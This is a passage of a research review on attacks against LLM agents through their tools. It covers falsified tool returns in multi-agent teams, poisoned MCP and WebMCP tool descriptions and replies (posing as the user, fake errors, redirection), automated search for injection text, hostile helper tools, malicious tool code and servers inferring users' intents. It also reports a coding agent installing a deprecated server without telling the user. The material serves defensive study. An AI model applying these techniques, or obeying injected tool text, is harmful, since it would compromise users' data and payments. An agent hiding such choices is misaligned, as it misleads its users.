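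Studies of teams with faulty agents differ on which team structure is most robust. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by planting error-prone agents in them. Performance fell by about 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, 10.5 per cent in flat ones and 23.7 per cent in linear ones. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the senior agent, which compares several agents' answers to the same sub-task.

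*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty communication between agents, found the opposite for hierarchies. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the affected runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical teams.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether unaltered information reaches the agent that makes the decision. The senior agent in the 2024 study could compare several versions of an answer. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the hierarchical team had a single path for the evidence, while the flat team also had a direct branch around the fault. The flat team's large advantage appeared when that branch already held the information that later agents needed. The invoice team's checker can therefore catch the false number if it looks up Harlow Printing's account in the firm's own records, but it has nothing to compare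 the number with if it reads only the fetcher's summary.

Yang and colleagues tested a situation close to that of the second checker. An agent delegated reading to another model and received only its report, which the researchers had falsified. When summarising documents, the agents repeated a false headline claim 40.1 per cent of the time. When answering questions about long documents, they adopted the false claim in 94.7 per cent of cases. Even on questions they had answered correctly without the report, the rate was 91.9 per cent.

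A second path for the evidence may also do little against errors that nobody notices. In matched runs in *When Messages Go Wrong*, flat teams failed 32.1 per cent of the time and sequential teams 94.6 per cent. But 51.6 per cent of the flat teams' failures were silent, against 18.6 per cent of the sequential teams' failures. Multiplying these figures gives silent failures in roughly 17 per cent of runs for both designs. The flat design mostly removed failures that someone could have noticed, while a covert attacker wants silent ones.

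### How much the planning adds

Yan and colleagues removed parts of Evo-Attacker one at a time and averaged the victims' scores over all three team designs:

| Version of the attacker | Code | Research | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.4 | 58.7 | 48.3 |
| Complete | 40.9 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
| Without the memory search | 52.5 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| Without weighing up past successes | 49.9 | 47.2 | 32.9 |
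| Without reinforcement learning | 55.2 | 51.0 | 36.9 |

The average code score under Forced Output, a much simpler attack, is 50.2, calculated from the same experiments. So on code, Evo-Attacker with any one part removed is about as damaging as Forced Output, or less damaging.

Training mattered less for other attacking models. GPT-4o-mini used the memory without any training and cut the victims' scores to 42.7 on code, 44.3 on research and 24.8 on web tasks. The trained Qwen model did about as much damage overall, but slightly less on web tasks. An attacker could apparently mount a similar attack without training a model, if they had a memory of past successes.

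Yan and colleagues did not run a basic control in which the attacker alters three returns at random, so their results do not show how much of the damage came from planning. Their closest test removes the weighing step, which makes the attacker use its budget less selectively, but a model still writes the edits to make the team fail. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of agents under ordinary faults, lists kinds of error that a random control could use: failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts and misleading content.

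Other experiments suggest that the content of a false return matters a great deal and that planning may matter less. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopt plausible false returns far more often than unrelated ones, so three random errors would probably do less harm than three careful ones. An attacker can return careful errors without a plan, though. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell from more than 98 per cent to between 19.8 and 26.2 per cent, even though the attack did not involve choosing when to strike or using any memory of earlier attacks.

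Even untargeted errors can substantially lower agents' scores. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) made one change at a time to the information that ten models worked from, such as removing a detail from the user's request or misdescribing a tool, while keeping every task solvable. The models' scores fell by an average of 21.8 per cent on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and by 26.4 per cent on tasks that involved several software applications. Evo-Attacker reduced the flat team's HumanEval score by 43 per cent. The tasks and models differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but untargeted errors could plausibly account for a fair part of the flat team's loss.

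A separate control is needed to test whether an attacker benefits from choosing when to act. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that prompt injections succeed more often the earlier an agent encounters them. If the same is true of false facts, an attacker that always alters the first three tool returns might do nearly as well as one that chooses which returns to alter. Yan and colleagues did not test this fixed rule.

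They varied the budget from one altered return to five, and the damage grew with it, most clearly on the research task, where later agents can often correct a single error. But they don't report how many calls the target agent made. Three altered returns would be less than a tenth of the total in a task with forty calls, but all of them in a task with three. WebArena tasks often take more than ten steps, while a short programming problem may take far fewer. Reporting the share of returns altered, as the earlier research on games did with steps, would make the budgets comparable.

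### What the attacker knows beyond the tool channel

Evo-Attacker's stated threat model lets it observe only the calls and returns of one agent, but Yan and colleagues also gave it the agent graph, the task and the identity of the target. Every memory entry includes these facts, and the attacking model receives them for the current job when it searches the memory and decides whether to act. Its input also has a field for the status of the team's task.

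An attacker in the tool channel could work out much of the task from the tool calls' arguments, but tool traffic is far less likely to reveal how many agents the firm uses or which agent reports to which. Yan and colleagues did not test the attack without this information, so how much the attack depends on it is unknown.

Other papers assume attackers with different access and knowledge. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker controls one data source and can watch the agent's visible actions, but knows neither the user's instruction nor the system prompt. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author as *Evo-Attacker*, gives the attacker access to the messages between agents, which the attacker in *Evo-Attacker* cannot see. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines gray-box attacks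 in a way that lets the attacker know a system's architecture. That definition fits the attacker in the *Evo-Attacker* experiments better than the one Yan and colleagues chose.

A bigger obstacle is that Evo-Attacker can't earn a reward or store a success without feedback on whether the team failed. In the experiments, the test suites provided that feedback. An attacker who has compromised a search service doesn't see the report that the customer's agents eventually write. The attacker might guess from later requests that something went wrong, but this would be slow and unreliable.

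In the published algorithm, each training step runs one task eight times, and training lasted 500 steps. That is 4,000 complete runs of the team, not counting the runs that filled the memory. Few attackers could run a live target that often without drawing attention, so a real attacker would have to train on a copy of the victim's system. Building a copy is feasible if the victim uses a well-known model and standard software, but harder if the victim has written its own roles and tools.

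It is unclear how close the copy must be. The starting memory held only shopping and programming episodes, yet the attack also worked on research tasks and in WebArena, which suggests that an attacker does not need to practise on the exact task. But Yan and colleagues do not list the tasks they used in the 500 training steps. They also do not say whether they retrained the attacker each time they tested the attack on a team running another model, or reused the one that had practised on Qwen3-14B.

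The attacker's position in the tool channel is also an assumption. Yan and colleagues ran everything in simulated environments and did not demonstrate hijacking a network or taking over a service. Controlling all of one agent's tools is also a stronger position than controlling one service. A programming agent's web search and code executor would normally belong to different organisations, and many firms run the code executor on their own machines. An intruder at the search company would control only the search results. Compromising a gateway that carries all of an agent's tool calls would provide the full access assumed in the threat model. So would breaking into the machine that runs the agent software, but an intruder there would have little reason to limit the attack to editing three tool returns.

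### Detectors and stronger victims

Yan and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the altered returns. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each read a tool call with its return and judged whether the answer fitted the request, contained malicious instructions or had an odd format. The models usually missed the altered returns, most often in research and web tasks, where one false fact appears among a lot of true text. A detector that reads a single return and has no independent source for its facts would be expected to miss such changes. Yan and colleagues do not report how often the detectors flagged genuine returns, so it is hard to tell how good the detectors were.

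*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes "iterative-adaptive" attackers, who improve through repeated attempts on the victim, from "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know which defence they face. Evo-Attacker improves through repeated attempts, but its reward does not include escaping detection, so an attacker trained against a particular detector might evade it more often than Evo-Attacker does. A monitor that follows the whole task would have more evidence than one that checks single tool returns. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many turns, is based on a similar idea, that gradual steering can evade safeguards that check only once.

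Yan and colleagues did not test cryptographic signatures on tool returns or strict allowlists for tool arguments. A signature would reveal changes made to the data between the service and the agent, but would not help against a service that signs false data itself.

The attacked models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Yan and colleagues attacked teams running on four models besides Qwen3-14B, and the stronger teams lost less on the MultiAgentBench research task. Scores fell by 16.2 points with GPT-4o-mini and 17.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24.2 with Ministral-3-8B and 27.4 with Llama-3.1-70B. The gap was smaller on WebShop, where scores fell by 25.9 points with GPT-4o-mini and 30.6 with Llama. For Ministral on WebShop, the paper lists a drop from 64.7 to 19.4 as 27.3 points, but the difference is 45.3.

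Newer models show a similar but unreliable tendency when faults are untargeted. On the professional tasks set by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7 per cent of its score and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8 per cent, both less than the average. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which have almost the same score on a general capability index, lost 4.4 and 46.6 per cent respectively. With only ten models, the link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant.

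Yang and colleagues found in their search tests that more capable models also still accept plausible false information. Evo-Attacker would probably do less damage to a team of current frontier models than it did to the Qwen3-14B teams, but the team would still be vulnerable when the falsified tool is its only source for a fact.

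## Tool servers that are malicious or have been taken over

The attackers described so far could change what a tool returned, but not the description the model reads to learn what the tool does. The owner of a tool server controls both. Many agents now find their tools through MCP, a standard Anthropic released in November 2024, and anyone can write a server for it.

### How a server reaches the model

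Suppose the archive that holds Harlow Printing's invoices offers an MCP server, and the firm connects its assistant to it. The agent software contains a client, a component that talks to servers. A payment then begins in three steps:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server answers with a list giving each tool's name, a description in plain language and a parameter schema, which states what arguments the tool takes.
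2. The client adds the list to the model's system prompt. The model reads it along with the user's request and plans the task.
3. The model's tool calls go to the server through the client, and the server's replies enter the conversation like any other tool return.

The owner of a tool server supplies text to the model before any call, in the tool descriptions, and after each call, in the results. The model reads a tool's description even if it never uses the tool. An attacker who runs an MCP server can therefore write some of the tool definitions. Hofer and colleagues assume otherwise in their optimisation problem, where tool definitions are part of x_fixed, the text an attacker cannot change.

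The owner of a malicious server can also run it normally until many people trust it, and then change its replies. Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this a "stealthy update" in *Invisible Threats from Model Context Protocol*. They point out that users and administrators typically inspect a tool's description and permissions when they install it. Inspecting the tool list again would not reveal the update, because the list stays the same. The security scanner in the Gemini CLI test worked this way. An intruder who takes over a legitimate server that people already trust can change the replies immediately.

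Descriptions can also change after approval. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, reports that some toolkits for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can fetch tool names and descriptions from a remote server when the agent loads them, so a reviewer who reads the published code may never see the text the model reads.

### Instructions before the call and after it

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of text on ten models. They took 304 working tools from an MCP directory and altered copies to make 405 hostile ones. They combined these with 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails, and six attacker goals, such as stopping a program on the user's computer. The agents also had tools for handling files and controlling the desktop, so an attack could do visible damage. An attack counted as successful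 if the test computer's state afterwards matched the attacker's goal.

The benchmark's 2,000 test cases cover three stages of a tool's use:

- During planning, the hostile tool has a name much like an honest tool's, a description that praises it, or a description that contains an instruction.
- During the call, its schema asks for an argument that the task does not need, so the model hands over extra information.
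- After the call, its reply tries to redirect the agent. A further test at this stage uses an honest tool that returns a poisoned document.

Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks in the replies of hostile tools. In the first, the attacker writes the reply as if it came from the user, saying that the earlier task is finished and setting a new one. In the second, the attacker reports a false error and tells the agent to carry out some action to get the tool's result. In the third, redirection, the attacker tells the agent that a different tool has replaced this one, and the replacement does the harm. The researchers always combined redirection with a request for an extra argument. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the ten models and the average for all ten.

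| Model | Instruction in description | Extra argument | Posing as the user | False error | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0 | 82.5 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 36.3 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4 | 92.5 | 65.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9 | 93.8 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 95.0 | 91.8 | 64.9 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
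| Average of ten | 20.2 | 76.5 | 45.7 | 39.2 | 53.8 |

GPT-4o-mini almost always obeyed tool returns that posed as the user and almost never obeyed commands in tool descriptions. GPT-5 ignored nearly every command in a tool return but followed 48.9 per cent of those in descriptions, and adding a return that posed as the user raised that rate only to 55.1 per cent. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to distrust tool returns but not tool lists, though the benchmark does not test this. Whatever the reason, a model's response to poisoned returns is weak evidence of how it will treat a poisoned description.

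The figures for posing as the user and for false errors come from tests in which the agent had no honest tool for the job, so it had to use the hostile one. When the agent could choose an honest tool instead, the average success rate of the false-error attack fell from 39.2 per cent to 14.6 per cent if the hostile tool had a lookalike name, and to 30.4 per cent if it had a description praising it.

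The extra-argument rates are less alarming than they look because, in the examples that Zhang and colleagues give, the argument is the name of the model the agent runs on, which few people would call a secret. GPT-5's 75.0 per cent in the redirection column shows that it will usually follow a notice that a tool has moved, but not that it would give the new tool a password. Honest software also issues such notices.

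Their main conclusion is that more capable models are more vulnerable. Nine of the ten models fit this pattern fairly well. The four that completed the fewest user tasks under attack (32 to 37 per cent) had average attack success rates of 20 to 30 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini completed 72 to 86 per cent of tasks and had attack success rates of 53 to 61 per cent. But the attacker's goals also require correct tool calls, so a model that fails at the user's task will often fail at the attacker's too. The weak models' low rates are therefore poor evidence that they resist attacks.

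GPT-5 is an exception to the pattern. It completed 84.3 per cent of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 37.2 per cent of the time, slightly below the average of 40.4 per cent. It also had the highest combined score on the benchmark, which multiplies the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. It scored 53.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet.

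Newer models still follow some malicious tool descriptions. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash with WebMCP, a protocol that lets websites offer tools directly to visiting agents. They added a tool described as a required step in the task. GPT-5.4 called it and gave it task data in 78 per cent of runs, Gemini in 62 per cent and Claude in 38 per cent. The agents still completed about four in five tasks, so the user would often have seen nothing wrong.

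Burying the same kind of instruction in 1,203 words of text about compliance standards worked less well on GPT-5.4 (35 per cent) and never on Claude, but better on Gemini (72 per cent). Lee and colleagues also tested the "read-only" label, a field in which a tool's author declares that the tool changes nothing. With the label and an otherwise neutral description, GPT-5.4 used the hostile tool in 60 per cent of runs, and Claude and Gemini used it every time. Without the label, none of them used it. In the same series of tests, a hostile description alone worked on Claude every time, compared with 38 per cent in the main experiment, so these rates depend heavily on the set-up.

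### Finding the right words without gradients

In the MSB tests, the replies used fixed wordings. A server's owner can also improve the wording by trial and error, and Shen and colleagues automated this. Their attacker controls every value in the server's replies but does not change the tool's name or description. It cannot see the victim's parameters, system prompt or earlier conversation. Its two goals are to make the agent recommend a fraudulent link and to make it send private data to the attacker with another tool.

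The attacker leaves the true reply r in place and adds text P in extra fields, so the agent receives a single record, r ∪ P. A weather report would still give the right temperature, which helps the added text pass as part of the service's reply.

Without gradients, the attacker has to run the agent and count. Each candidate P goes into the tool's reply for M = 20 different user requests, each handled by a model drawn at random from a pool, and receives the score

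$$S(P) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}(\text{attack } j \text{ succeeds})$$

With 20 runs, the score moves in steps of 0.05, making it much coarser than a gradient, but it directly measures what the attacker wants. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then proposes new versions of the best candidates. Its input includes each candidate's full ancestry in order of score, showing which changes helped. While a candidate scores below 0.5, the model may change both the names and the contents of the added fields. Above that, it refines only the contents. The search stops at a score of 0.9 for fraud or 0.8 for data theft.

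This method, called TIP, resembles TAP, the search that Hofer and colleagues used. Unlike TAP, it uses a record of earlier attempts, imitates the tool's normal output and, where the agent has a defence, uses information about it. The table gives TIP's success rate in per cent, with the number of queries the search needed in brackets.

| Defence | Product search | Weather | Travel booking | Shipping |
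|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 (100) | 100 (80) | 100 (20) | 95 (60) |
| Warning in the prompt | 100 (20) | 92 (300) | 61 (820) | 95.9 (40) |
| Tool return enclosed in safety instructions | 100 (260) | 93 (60) | 36 (2,420) | 49 (1,780) |
| Trained detector | 90 (140) | 96.7 (840) | 97.8 (20) | 68.2 (2,560) |
| Filter for improbable text | 100 (40) | 100 (320) | 94 (320) | 93 (440) |

The attacker's goal is fraud with the product and weather tools and data theft with the booking and shipping tools. Without a defence, TAP reached a success rate of about 90 per cent on the fraud tools after about 2,500 queries and never succeeded at data theft. Every query count is a multiple of 20, which suggests that one query is one run of the agent. If so, a count of 20 means that the first candidate the attacker scored was already good enough, so the agents with that count hardly test the attacker's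 search.

Shen and colleagues say in their summary that TIP keeps more than 50 per cent of its effectiveness against the four defences. The success rate was below 50 per cent in two of the sixteen defended cases, at 36 and 49 per cent. Both cases were data theft attacks against the defence that encloses tool returns in safety instructions, and each took well over a thousand queries.

The attack on defended agents also requires more knowledge than the stated threat model allows. The search uses a description of the defence and adjusts when the defence blocks a candidate. When the researchers removed this information and tested against the trained detector, the success rate fell to zero on all four victim models. Someone who runs a weather server does not normally learn which filter a customer uses or what it blocked. They would have to guess the defence and practise the attack on a copy of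 it.

An attacker can develop malicious text on other models and then use it against the target, at least among older models. Text developed on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of trials on Llama 3.3 70B, with no defence in place. Hofer and colleagues found no such transfer from small models to GPT-5. The difference may be partly due to the target models, since Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and GPT-5 ignored almost every command in a reply in the MSB tests. It may also be partly due to the attacker's goal, because an agent can recommend a link without making a tool call. Shen and colleagues attacked only one commercial model, GPT-4o, in a single demonstration in the code editor VS Code. A user asked for the weather in Banff, and the agent gave the correct forecast followed by the attacker's link.

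They argue that even a low success rate is dangerous in a popular tool, since 1 per cent of a million calls a day is 10,000 successful attacks a day. A failed attempt usually looks like an ordinary reply, so the attacker can keep trying. An owner who attacked every customer would run a growing risk of being noticed, but the server reads the arguments of each call before it answers, so it could attack only a few valuable customers.

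### Reaching data that other tools hold

Li and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls one tool can reach data from other services, because the agent carries data from one tool to the next. The attacker presents the hostile tool as a help with another tool's work. Suppose the firm's assistant can also use a tool that supposedly checks bank details before a payment. The assistant fetches the Harlow invoice from an archive, passes the account number to the checker and receives a "corrected" number, which it sends to the bank. The attacker has changed the payment without access to the archive or the bank.

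Li and colleagues found that many real tools could be exploited by such helpers. One tool for financial news accepts only stock ticker symbols, so an agent asked about a company has to supply the symbol. When they added a tool described as converting company names into symbols, the agent called it first, although the underlying model could already produce the symbols without it. In another run, a hostile helper changed Netflix to Nike, so the agent would have looked up the wrong share price. A hostile tool can also be designed to run after the tool it targets. One was presented as a checker of financial data and raised every share price by 10 per cent.

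They call stealing data in this way "harvesting" and changing it "polluting". Harvesting works through the parameter schema. For example, a tool described as validating a location can list the user's current address among its arguments, and the agent will fill it in if the address appears anywhere in the conversation.

To find out how common the weakness is, Li and colleagues built a program that writes a hostile helper for a given tool and tries it out on an agent, usually one running GPT-4o. They tested 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, a similar framework:

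| Outcome | Tools affected | Share of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called the hostile helper before or after the tool | 50 | 75% |
| The helper obtained data connected with the tool | 48 | 72% |
| The helper changed the tool's input or output | 45 | 68% |

A tool counts as affected if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so these figures don't measure how often a user would suffer the attack. Still, many of the hijackings were reliable. In each framework, a helper that ran before the tool succeeded in all five attempts for at least half of the affected tools. Changing data was less reliable, succeeding in at least two of five attempts for half of the tools vulnerable to it.

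GPT-4o called the helper before the tool in 75.2 per cent of attempts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 57.9 per cent and Llama-4-Scout in 25.9 per cent. Llama-4-Scout had the lowest score of the three on the public ranking LMArena, and according to Li and colleagues it often failed to detect that one tool depended on the other. This is more convincing evidence than the MSB averages that ability adds to risk, because a good agent should use a helpful-looking tool at the right moment. Filters that look for suspicious instructions made little difference in Li and colleagues' tests because the helper's output contains none.

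Li and colleagues did not test MCP servers. They argue that the attack would work there too, because agents also choose MCP tools by their descriptions. The MSB results for praising and lookalike tools provide some support for this argument.

### Harm in the tool's own code

A remote server receives only what the agent sends it, but many people install tools on their own computers, where the tool's code runs with the agent's privileges. That code can open the agent's files, including its memory and the file that holds its passwords and access keys. The attacker needs the model to call the tool only once, and after that even a model that ignores every injected instruction offers no protection.

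*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 things a malicious tool's code could do. Five breach confidentiality, for example by sending stored files to the attacker or misusing the user's access keys. Four damage the agent's data or bring in foreign programs. The other four make the agent slow or unusable, for example by encrypting its files or occupying its processors. The tool sees the user's request or other tools' results only if the agent passes them as arguments.

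Hu and colleagues used language models to write tools with each malicious behaviour, and ran every tool in a test environment to confirm that it worked. Safety training did not stop the models from writing the code. A working tool cost from 1.3 US cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers produced 1,300 purely malicious tools and 5,727 genuine ones with a malicious function added. They ran a sample of 130 altered tools by hand, and all still did their advertised job.

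They then tried six scanners. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed nearly all the malicious tools. The most sensitive approach was to reject a tool if any of the six scanners flagged it. This missed between 0.5 and 21.5 per cent of the altered tools, depending on the behaviour, but it also rejected about two-thirds of 1,147 harmless code repositories. Its overall accuracy was 81.4 per cent, whereas rejecting everything would have scored 86 per cent because the test set contained 7,027 malicious tools.

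Cisco's scanner for MCP tools did better on a narrower task. It wrongly flagged at most 1.9 per cent of harmless repositories in any category. It caught 80 to 90 per cent of the altered tools that copied or sent out data, but none of those that planted false records in the agent's memory. A marketplace with access to the source code could use the scanner to detect tools that steal data. When a tool runs on its owner's server, outsiders cannot scan the code, and the owner can replace it at any time.

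### How a hostile tool gets onto the list

In all of these studies the researchers built the hostile tools themselves, so the results show what could happen once an agent has such a tool, not how often people install one. Getting a tool published seems easy. Hu and colleagues report that the directory mcp.so listed more than 20,000 tools about a year after it opened, and that another, skillsmp, listed more than 934,000 after a few months. According to Li and colleagues, anyone can submit an MCP server without restriction, and some platforms for other agent tools don't vet submissions either.

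An attacker who publishes a hostile tool still needs users to install it, but users can do so without choosing it by name. LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools, and one hostile tool can go unnoticed among several good ones. Shen and colleagues note that unofficial installation programs set up MCP servers automatically and often skip integrity checks.

With WebMCP, someone can attack an agent without publishing a tool or running the website. Web pages commonly load scripts from other companies, for advertising or to deliver shared code. Lee and colleagues assume that an attacker has compromised one of these scripts. The script can replace a genuine tool with another of the same name, or register the name before the genuine tool does. The researchers tested both methods in four tasks, including an online purchase and a driver update. Registering the name first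 worked in every run, and replacing the tool worked in 94 per cent. The model has little chance of detecting either attack, because a tool with the expected name is present.

However, the replacement was easy to notice because agents finished only 17 or 18 per cent of these tasks. The false tool usually stalled the work at its first step. A more careful attacker could presumably pass the call on to the real function, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

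In a separate test of timing, replacing the tool worked every time before the agent started and never after the agent had fetched the tool list. Lee and colleagues conclude that the attacker must act before the first call to the genuine tool, but two of the failed replacements came before any call, which suggests an earlier deadline. That is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which replacing the tool during the session usually succeeded.

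Even without an agent, a hostile script can read what a customer types into a page. A script that controls one of an agent's tools can also request information that never appeared on the page, from the user's earlier messages or from other tools.

Agents also install servers themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a study by the security company Glow Labs of records from real coding sessions. Asked to set up an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent chose an abandoned example server from Anthropic over GitHub's own. In 98 per cent of the sessions studied, the agent seems to have supplied the outdated name from its training data. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an abandoned server came up, so the figure does not measure how often installations go wrong overall. In one session the agent checked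 the package, read that it was deprecated and installed it without telling the user.

According to Help Net Security, these abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. Download counts exceed the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the servers but no sign that anyone had exploited them. The maintainers replied that they had archived the code in May 2025 and would not fix it.

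Nobody has taken over these servers, but the worst flaw would let an attacker do much the same damage just by putting text in front of an agent. It affects a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. A prompt injection can make that server run any command on the user's computer, even though the user approved only web browsing.

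## What a tool service learns from the requests it receives

A tool service can harm its users while answering every call correctly, by keeping a copy of what the agent sent. Cryptographers call such a party semi-honest, or honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol exactly but studies whatever it legitimately sees. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) applies the term to tool operators who log and analyse the arguments they receive "for profiling, resale, or surveillance". It also considers proxies and gateways that decrypt traffic in transit, and anyone who can combine the calls that one user makes to several tools.

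Defences against false data and injected instructions have nothing to detect here. If the invoice archive only logs the requests it receives, the invoice it sends is genuine, so a signature on it would verify, the account number would match the firm's own records, and a scan would find no injected instructions. TLS does not help either, because the archive is the intended recipient of the requests. The firm can log the requests its agent sends but cannot see what the archive does with them.

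### Inferring the purpose of a task

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentMiner*, assume a trustworthy agent and a remote MCP server that is semi-honest. The server never sees the user's question. It sees the documentation of its own tools, the name and arguments of each call, and the result it returns. From these, a language model reconstructs what the user wanted. For each call, it takes three steps:

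1. It guesses a purpose from the tool's name and description.
2. It narrows the guess using the arguments.
3. It checks the guess against the returned result and corrects it if necessary.

The model then merges its guesses for all the calls into one statement of the user's intent. In one example, an agent looks up the languages of "BR" and the tool returns Portuguese, which confirms that the code means Brazil. When the researchers withheld the arguments, the model's guess mentioned Portuguese but no country.

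A series of calls can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose the firm that owes money to Harlow Printing uses a single business-information service for four small jobs in one week:

| Call | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|
| late_interest(amount = 1840, days = 45) | Someone is checking an overdue invoice |
| office_listings(city = Leeds, desks = 6) | A firm wants a small office |
| notice_period(years_employed = 2) | An employer is looking up a rule |
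| loan_rates(type = invoice finance, amount = 30000) | A firm is comparing loans |

A firm that pays late, looks at small offices, checks how much notice it owes an employee and wants to borrow against its invoices may well be short of cash, even though financial trouble appears in none of the arguments. Harlow Printing would want to know that before printing anything more on credit.

Yao and colleagues tested their method on ToolACE, a synthetic collection of 11,300 dialogues, of which 1,043 involve tool calls. Six models guessed the user's original question, and three other models judged whether each guess matched it. The judges accepted 85.5 per cent of Gemini 2.5's guesses, 84.3 per cent of GPT-4.1's and 73.2 per cent of Qwen3's, the lowest of the six. The method beat simpler prompts to the same models by 16.7 per cent on average.

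A correct guess here may reveal very little. The judges were told to ignore wording and accept any guess with a similar underlying aim. In one case the user asked for a list of upcoming Azure events and the model guessed exactly that, but the server had to know this to answer the request. In the paper's medical case, the model inferred that the user wanted to manage high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes through diet, but the agent had put all three conditions in the arguments.

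ToolACE also contains few sensitive requests. Only 204 of its dialogues include the word "health", and some of those are about the environment. In Yao and colleagues' formal set-up, one server receives every call in the session. If the firm in the example had used four unconnected services, each would have received only one row of the table.

### Inferring who the user is

For *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 fictional people with 17 attributes each, including citizenship, religion and phone number. A language model wrote four tasks for each person, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. An agent carried out the 4,000 tasks with real tools from 25 MCP servers. An attacking model then had to infer all 17 attributes from the record of tool calls, without seeing the conversation.

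| What the attacking model sees | Attributes it gets right |
|---|---|
| No calls | 18.0% |
| One server's calls during one task | 24.2% |
| All calls during one task | 26.3% |
| All calls during four tasks by the same person | 32.8% |

The calls help the model, but much less than IntentMiner's 85 per cent might suggest. With all the calls from one task, the model got citizenship right 57.7 per cent of the time and religion 50.0 per cent. It almost never recovered exact identifiers, finding 34 names, one phone number and no email addresses or government identity numbers in 16,000 attempts.

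The design of the test could have made the attack look weaker or stronger than it would be in practice. The model that wrote the tasks had instructions to leave out personal identifiers, which helps explain why so few turned up. But it had each person's full profile, so its tasks may reflect that profile more closely than a real person's requests would.

Tool-call arguments revealed the most. With only the tools' names, documentation and order of use, the attacking model scored 14.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the arguments raised its score to 27.7 per cent, slightly above its score with the complete record. The results that tools return can mislead an observer, because a list of hotels includes many that the user would never book.

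### More than the task requires

An agent often sends a tool more information than it needs. Li and Xu give the example of a user who asks for the weather forecast near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The weather service needs only the city and date, but the agent sends the hospital's name and full address, from which the service can infer that the user probably has cancer.

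Agents send tool services unnecessary private details even when nobody is attacking them. In 20 everyday tasks, Li and Xu found at least one such detail in 81 to 88 per cent of the tool calls made by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, found the same behaviour in four newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. They measured how often agents silently sent values they should have withheld or asked the user about first. The rate averaged 84 per cent on ordinary travel, shopping and healthcare tasks, and 76 per cent on tasks with stricter limits.

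A semi-honest service may receive private details it did not request if its tool specification includes a loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context". Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs, in which 36.9 per cent had at least one such field.

An attacker can get the agent to send more than it would on its own. To fetch the Harlow invoice, the agent has to send the supplier's name and the month. It might also volunteer that the firm needs the invoice before moving to a smaller office. An attacker might get it to include the firm's bank balance too, by claiming that the archive requires the balance for verification. If the archive itself makes that claim, it is no longer semi-honest.

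Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this kind of pressure. They define an unauthorised disclosure by three conditions. With C for the agent's context and A for the set of disclosures that the policy allows, the conditions amount to:

$$d \in C, \qquad d \to f, \qquad (s, d, p, r, f) \notin A$$

An agent violates the policy when it writes data from its context, or something derived from that data, into a tool call field where the policy does not allow it. Whether the policy allows it depends on the data, its source, the field, the purpose of the call and the recipient. An agent may therefore be allowed to read a user's income but not to send it to a marketing service.

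In the experiment, the agent had to draft a product offer. Its context included a fictional person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which it had permission to send. The attacker controlled no tool and could only add a memo to the task's documents. The memo claimed that a launch review required these details. Dong and colleagues used six levels of pressure, from no memo to an order from a supposed compliance lead. They tested each level under four privacy rules and ran each combination once on each of five models, for 120 sessions in total.

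| Privacy rule given to the agent | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Send as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
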